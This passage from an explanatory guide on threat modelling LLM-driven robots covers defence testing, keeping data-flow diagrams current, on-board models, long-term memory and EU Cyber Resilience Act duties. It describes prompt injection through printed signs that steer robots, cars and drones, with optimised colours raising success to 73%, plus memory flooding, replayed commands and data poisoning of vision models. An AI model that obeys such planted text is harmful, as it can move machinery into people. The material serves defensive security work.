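Tests of a defence also need to measure its drawbacks, because a defence that kept the robot from ever moving would block every attack on its movement. Liu and colleagues ask researchers to report false stops, delay, lost performance on ordinary jobs, and how often the robot recovers after the defence intervenes. They also ask researchers to disclose whether the planner and its checker share a model or an input that an attacker could corrupt. In the sorting study, the planner and checker shared both a model and such an input.

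### Simulation or a real robot?

A simulator can repeat a scene thousands of times, change one condition at a time and record exactly where everything ends up, without anyone getting hurt if the attack works. But Liu and colleagues warn that simulators often idealise vision, movement, communication delays and emergency stops. For example, a command that arrives instantly in simulation might reach the real robot only after a worker has stepped into the aisle.

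A real robot includes those details, but each trial takes longer and can cause damage. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest three levels of testing. Researchers first run the attack many times in a standard simulator, then check whether it still works with real cameras and other sensors, and finally try it on a robot that senses, plans and moves. For dangerous trials, they recommend safety cages, low speed and force, soft targets and an independent emergency stop.

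The sorting study and CHAI's vehicle test belong mostly to the middle level. They are therefore good evidence about printed text, lighting and camera angles, but they can't show whether a robot would notice its mistake on the next frame or brake before a collision.

Low speed makes the physical trials safer, but a robot that stops in time at walking pace may not do so at full speed. The team still has to work out the stopping distance for normal operation. It can also use the slow trials to measure the real delay between command and braking, then put that figure into the simulator.

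### What a failed attack shows

An attack can fail because the attacker chose the wrong version of it. In one of CHAI's driving examples, a sign had no effect until the researchers changed its colours and kept the wording. In the landing task, the phrases that the first model proposed fooled GPT-4o about 26% of the time when the researchers tried them all in plain colours. The success rate was 73% after the search chose the phrase and colours together. A team that tried one black-and-white sign and saw the drone land safely would therefore have learned very little about whether the drone was vulnerable to this attack.

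Failures don't carry over well from one model to another either. One of the sorting notes always worked on Gemini under two versions of the command but never on GPT-4o or Qwen.

The number of trials matters too. If an attack fails 30 times out of 30, a true success rate of almost 10% is still plausible, because

$$(1 - 0.095)^{30} \approx 0.05$$

This assumes the trials are independent. Ten repeats with the same photograph and command are not independent, because the model will usually give a similar answer each time. The sorting study's 5,670 trials used 63 different images, so they cover less variety than 5,670 independent trials would.

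A failed attack is more informative if the team knows where it stopped. If E5 ignored the sign, different wording or a different model might change the result. If E5 followed the sign and P2 rejected the destination because it wasn't on the operator's list, the same rule should stop any other sign that directs the robot there. The team could then lower the threat's feasibility rating, but it should keep the threat in the threat model and record the tested version, the number of attempts and the control that stopped the attack.

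## How is a threat model kept up to date?

A threat model describes a robot as it was when the team analysed it. The team will keep changing the robot, and each change can make one part of the threat model wrong while the rest still holds. For the ground robot, these are the events most likely to make part of the threat model out of date.

| Event | What to look at again | Assumption that may no longer hold |
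| --- | --- | --- |
| A new LLM version behind the same interface | E5 and DF6 | Earlier attack tests still apply |
| A new tool or skill | D2 and P2, plus crossing (iv) if the tool contacts an outside service | A bad plan can use only the old list of actions |
| A new sensor | P5 or P6, and crossing (iii) or (vi) | The team knows every way that words can reach the prompt |
| Long-term memory | D1, P4 and any new data store | An injection ends with the job |
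| A second robot | DF7, TB2 and any flow between the robots | No robot can deceive another |
| A new catalogue release | The codes next to each threat | The codes still mean what they did |
| A reported incident | The element most like the one in the incident | That attack was too difficult to matter |

A new sensor can affect more than the crossing where it is installed. Nagaraja and colleagues note that spoken commands would open new routes at crossings (iii) and (vi), which their method could handle without changing its structure. A microphone also affects crossing (i). A task typed into P1 comes from a logged-in account, but a microphone picks up both the operator and a passer-by on the same flow, so the team has to decide how the robot will tell them apart.

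Adding a second robot could let an attacker record a command sent to one robot and replay it to the other, so each command on DF7 needs to specify its recipient. If the robots share D1, hostile text that one picks up can also reach the other's prompts, even if the two never communicate directly.

A team may overlook retraining because it happens away from the working robot. If the team retrains P5's vision model on footage from the site camera, DF13 supplies training data as well as live video. Someone who repeatedly shows the camera misleading scenes might then influence the next version of the model. This is data poisoning, which *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes from adversarial examples. The team has to add the training process and its data to the diagram before it can look for such threats.

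### Moving the LLM onto the robot

Suppose the team replaces the cloud LLM with a smaller one that runs on the robot. The company now controls the computer and the model file, so the model is no longer an external entity. The team removes E5 and draws the new model as a process, P7, inside TB2.

Nagaraja and colleagues expect this change to merge crossings (ii) and (v) and to end attacks on prompts as they travel over the network. Whether it ends those attacks depends on what else moves. The table compares two designs in which P7 cannot contact outside services by itself.

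| Flows | Cloud LLM | Only the model moves | P1 to P5 and their data stores move too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DF5, DF6 (prompt and plan) | Crossing (ii) | Merged crossing | Inside TB2 |
| DF7, DF8, DF9 (commands, reports and sensor data) | Crossing (v) | Merged crossing | Inside TB2 |
| DF14, DF15 (the LLM's own lookups) | Crossing (iv) | Gone | Gone |
| DF1 to DF4, DF13 (operator, outside services and camera) | Cross TB1 | Cross TB1 | Cross TB2 |
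| DF10, DF11 (robot and surroundings) | Cross TB2 | Cross TB2 | Cross TB2 |

If only the model moves to the robot, P3 still has to send it every prompt from the edge server, now over the same wireless link as the commands. An attacker near the site could therefore still intercept a prompt. Each plan would also travel from the robot to P2 and come back as commands, so a team would probably move the planning software too. If it does, TB1 disappears and only crossings (i), (iii), (iv) and (vi) remain.

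When everything runs on the robot, several threats go away. No outside provider receives the prompts, so none can store or leak them. The robot no longer needs a password for an LLM service, and nobody can run up its bill. An attacker can't redirect P3 to a false LLM server or feed the planner a poisoned reply through a lookup that the operators can't observe. P2 still fetches maps and weather reports over DF3 and DF4, but the team can inspect those replies.

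Other threats become more serious. In the original design, a crafted video frame could exploit P5's image-decoding software and run an attacker's code on the edge server. The same frame would now run that code on the robot, next to the motor controller. A carelessly processed reply from the model could also let an attacker run code there. The check on plans therefore needs to run on separate hardware that the attacker's code can't reach.

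If jamming cuts the link, the original robot might keep executing its last command, but a robot that plans for itself could keep making new plans while nobody can reach it. The team therefore has to decide how long the robot may work without contact and what it does when that time runs out.

Processing power is another new concern. An attacker who makes P7 reason for a long time no longer costs the company money, but may slow down perception or the stopping-distance check if either shares a processor with P7.

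The change hardly affects the length of the analysis. The team has two STRIDE questions to answer for an external entity and six for a process, so redrawing E5 as P7 increases the total from 136 to 140. Removing DF14 and DF15 reduces it to 134. The team also has to add the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, as a data store (D4), with a flow that loads them into P7. That brings the total to 141, not counting the route by which new weights arrive, which is a new crossing of TB2.

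The assumptions need more rewriting than the diagram.

| Original assumption | With everything on the robot |
| --- | --- |
| An outside company controls the model, so attacks on its training and supply chain are out of scope | The team chooses, stores and updates the weights, so it has to check where they came from and whether anyone has altered them |
| The LLM is an untrusted adviser | Still true, although P7 is now inside TB2 |
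| The planning software runs on one host under the same administrators | That host now moves around a site where strangers may be able to touch it |
| An attacker with time alone with the robot may tamper with its sensor hardware | The same person may be able to copy or replace the weights, the safety rules and the session memory |

The second row is the easiest to get wrong. An analyst who sees P7 inside a trust boundary may stop questioning its plans, even though the model separates instructions from data no better than it did in the cloud. Drawing another boundary around P7 would keep DF6 on the list of flows to examine.

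After the team replaces the AI model, a hostile sign in front of the site camera still works the same way. The team has to repeat its tests, though, because the old model's results don't show how often the new one will follow the sign's instructions.

### Adding long-term memory

Suppose the team then lets the robot remember what it learns about the site from month to month. The diagram gains a data store (D5), a flow that writes to it and a flow from it to P4. These add ten STRIDE questions, for a total of 151, but no new trust-boundary crossings, because all three are inside TB2. A team that reviewed only the crossings would miss the change.

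No threat disappears. The main assumption to rewrite is that clearing D1 after each job removes any hostile text. The team now has to specify who or what may write to D5, how long entries last and how to find a bad entry. The team could keep dated copies of D5 and restore one from before the attack, but the robot would lose everything it had learned since that copy was made.

The memory also makes a stolen robot more valuable, because D5 may hold months of observations about the site and its workers. An attacker might flood D5 with trivial entries until it discards a useful one, such as a note that a ramp is unsafe. To keep track of these threats, the team could draw a trust boundary between D5 and P4 and treat everything in D5 as outside input.

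### Keeping the diagram as a file

A diagram in a slide deck soon becomes outdated because engineers can change the robot's software without opening the slides. A team can keep the diagram as a text file next to the robot's code. Two open tools support this. Threagile reads a description of the system in YAML, a plain-text format for structured data, and pytm reads one written in Python. An engineer who connects P2 to a new service can then add the matching data flow to the diagram in the same change, so a reviewer sees both. The version-control system records who changed the diagram and when, and an automatic job can repeat the analysis after each change.

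Arp, Hüller and colleagues (2026), in *xDECAF*, describe an open tool that could do this repeated analysis. The team attaches labels to the elements of a data-flow diagram and to the data. For each output of an element, it also writes a rule for which labels the outgoing data carries. The tool follows the labels along every route and compares the result with constraints that the team has written. A constraint names a source, a destination and one of four verbs: "flows", "always flows", "never flows" or "not always flows". "Never flows" means

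$$\neg \exists x\, \varphi(x)$$

where *x* is a data flow and $\varphi(x)$ is true if its source and destination both match the constraint. A single matching flow is therefore a violation.

On the original ground robot, the team could label the site camera's video "public", because strangers can influence it, and label P6 "motion". The constraint would be that public data must never flow to a motion element. If P5, P4, P3, E5 and P2 all pass the label on, xDECAF reports a violation that runs from the camera to the wheels. The team can't cut that route, since the robot needs the camera. It could instead add the plan check between P3 and P2, with a rule that changes a plan's label from "public" to "checked" as it leaves the check. xDECAF would then stop reporting the violation, but would report it again if an engineer later added a shortcut from P3 to P2 that avoids the check.

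The tool does not test the team's claim that the check works. A plan check that approved every plan would produce the same clean result as a working one, as long as its rule changed the label.

Loops are also a difficulty because xDECAF resolves them with heuristics (rules of thumb). The ground robot's diagram has several loops, including the one through its surroundings. A team should confirm on a small example that the tool still reports a known violation.

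Arp and colleagues supply 26 example models with documented constraints and expected violations. The models have between 7 and 923 nodes, and each takes at most a minute to analyse, which is fast enough to run on every change. In another test, researchers applied the tool to 132 diagrams of open-source applications, some of them repaired by hand to fix security problems. The diagrams came from an existing dataset prepared for security research. The results matched expectations for 115 diagrams. Manual inspection traced the other 17, about one in eight of the total, to mistakes in the hand-made diagrams rather than to the tool.

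Combined with source code analysis, the tool also helped uncover an encryption-related vulnerability in open-source software for electric-vehicle charging stations.

OWASP Threat Dragon and Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool rely on fixed threat libraries, which Arp and colleagues consider a limitation. With xDECAF, a team can write its own constraint about strangers' words reaching the motors, but the tool won't warn about dangers that no constraint covers.

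### A new model in an unchanged diagram

None of these tools can detect a change in how the model behaves. If the provider replaces E5 with a new version, the prompt still leaves on DF5 and the plan still returns on DF6, so the file stays the same and every constraint gives the same result.

Judging by the fruit-sorting experiment of Samarakoon and colleagues, switching from Qwen3-VL-32B to Gemini 2.5 Flash would make an attack with printed notes about six times as likely to succeed, even though the system's data-flow diagram would stay the same.

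The team should record the exact model version in the threat model and, if the provider allows it, stay on that version until it has tested the next one. The tests should include ordinary jobs and genuine warnings as well as hostile signs. If the provider can change the model without notice, the team has to repeat the tests on a schedule and accept that the robot may run an untested version between tests.

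P5 has the same problem, because its vision model can change while its symbol on the diagram stays the same. Zhang and colleagues point out that ordinary software methods often cope badly with models that need versioning, continued training and constant monitoring. They want security work to continue throughout a model's life, and they define eight roles to share it. A small robotics company is unlikely to have eight people for this work, but it can name one person who must approve each new model.

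A change at the site can also affect the threats without changing the diagram. If a warehouse opens a collection point for customers, E2 is still one external entity, but far more people can now put up a sign. Somebody is more likely to notice this if the file containing the diagram also states the assumption that only staff enter the building and gives a date for reviewing it.

### What the rules require

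The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that connects to a device or network, which includes most robots that use AI. Article 13 requires manufacturers to assess a product's cybersecurity risks, including risks to users' health and safety, and to document the assessment and update it as appropriate during the support period. The support period is at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time.

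The main duties under the Cyber Resilience Act apply from 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* (July 2026). The duty to report incidents has applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product has 24 hours to send a first warning to the authorities. This duty also applies to robots already on the market, as SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026) explains.

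Article 13 requires manufacturers to assess risk, but it doesn't prescribe a data-flow diagram, STRIDE or any other method. The assessment has to consider the product's intended purpose, foreseeable use and operating conditions, and how long people will use it. It goes into a technical file whose contents are listed in Annex VII of the Act, so a manufacturer should check that list before deciding what drawings it needs.

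In practice, a manufacturer would struggle to do without a record of its data flows, because it needs one to tell whether they have changed. The Act treats a product as new after a "substantial modification", which is a change that affects its compliance with the security requirements or alters its intended purpose. The manufacturer then has to show again that the product complies. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* reports that, under the Commission's final guidance, even a security update may count if it materially alters data flows or adds interfaces that outsiders can reach, in a way the original assessment didn't foresee.

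Whether an update counts as a substantial modification can depend on whether the company foresaw it. A draft of the guidance from March 2026 by the European Commission gives the example of a dashboard that displays data from machines and later gains the ability to control them, which is a substantial modification. In another example, a monitoring system also gains automatic control, but the update is not substantial because its maker had assessed this from the start, along with an operator override and a fail-safe state. By that reasoning, a robot maker that expects to move the LLM on board could save work by assessing both designs before the first sale.

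The draft also listed questions for judging an update, which cover whether it introduces new interfaces, new places where code runs or new outside dependencies, whether it enables new attacks, and whether it changes the likelihood or impact of known ones. Moving the LLM onto the robot removes an outside dependency but adds a new place where code runs, so the maker would have to reassess the risks.

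The manufacturer must keep the assessment current even if a change is not substantial. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) adds that repeating the same security tests at intervals isn't enough, because the manufacturer must also review whether new threats require new tests. For a robot with an LLM, testing with a fixed set of hostile signs from two years ago would probably not meet this requirement. The guidance is not binding, but it shows how the Commission reads the law.

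It also limits a company's freedom to accept a risk. Orrick reports that the manufacturer has to measure the remaining risk against an appropriate level of security, not against its own costs or tolerance for risk. SCHUTZWERK, a security consultancy, gives the example that a manufacturer can't replace authentication on the control interface with a note telling customers to use the product only on trusted networks. On the ground robot, the manufacturer could not use such a note to justify leaving commands on DF7 unsigned.

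SCHUTZWERK recommends a short review before each release. The team lists changes to interfaces, data flows, privileges and dependencies, checks whether the threat model is still accurate, and stores the updated model with the test results. The advice comes from a company that sells such assessments, but it suits a diagram kept under version control, because the version-control software can produce much of the list.

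Other rules for robots and similar machines also focus on risk. EU machinery law and ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, both start with an assessment of how a machine could hurt people. Carmakers that follow ISO/SAE 21434 have to assess cybersecurity risks and justify the ones they accept. The guidance on AI in operational technology from CISA and its partners is not legally binding.

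In their playbook for medical devices, MITRE and MDIC describe a threat model as covering both development before the sale and maintenance after it. They demonstrate data-flow diagrams and other kinds of drawing, and don't prescribe one method. The US Food and Drug Administration paid for the playbook, but following it does not by itself satisfy US law.
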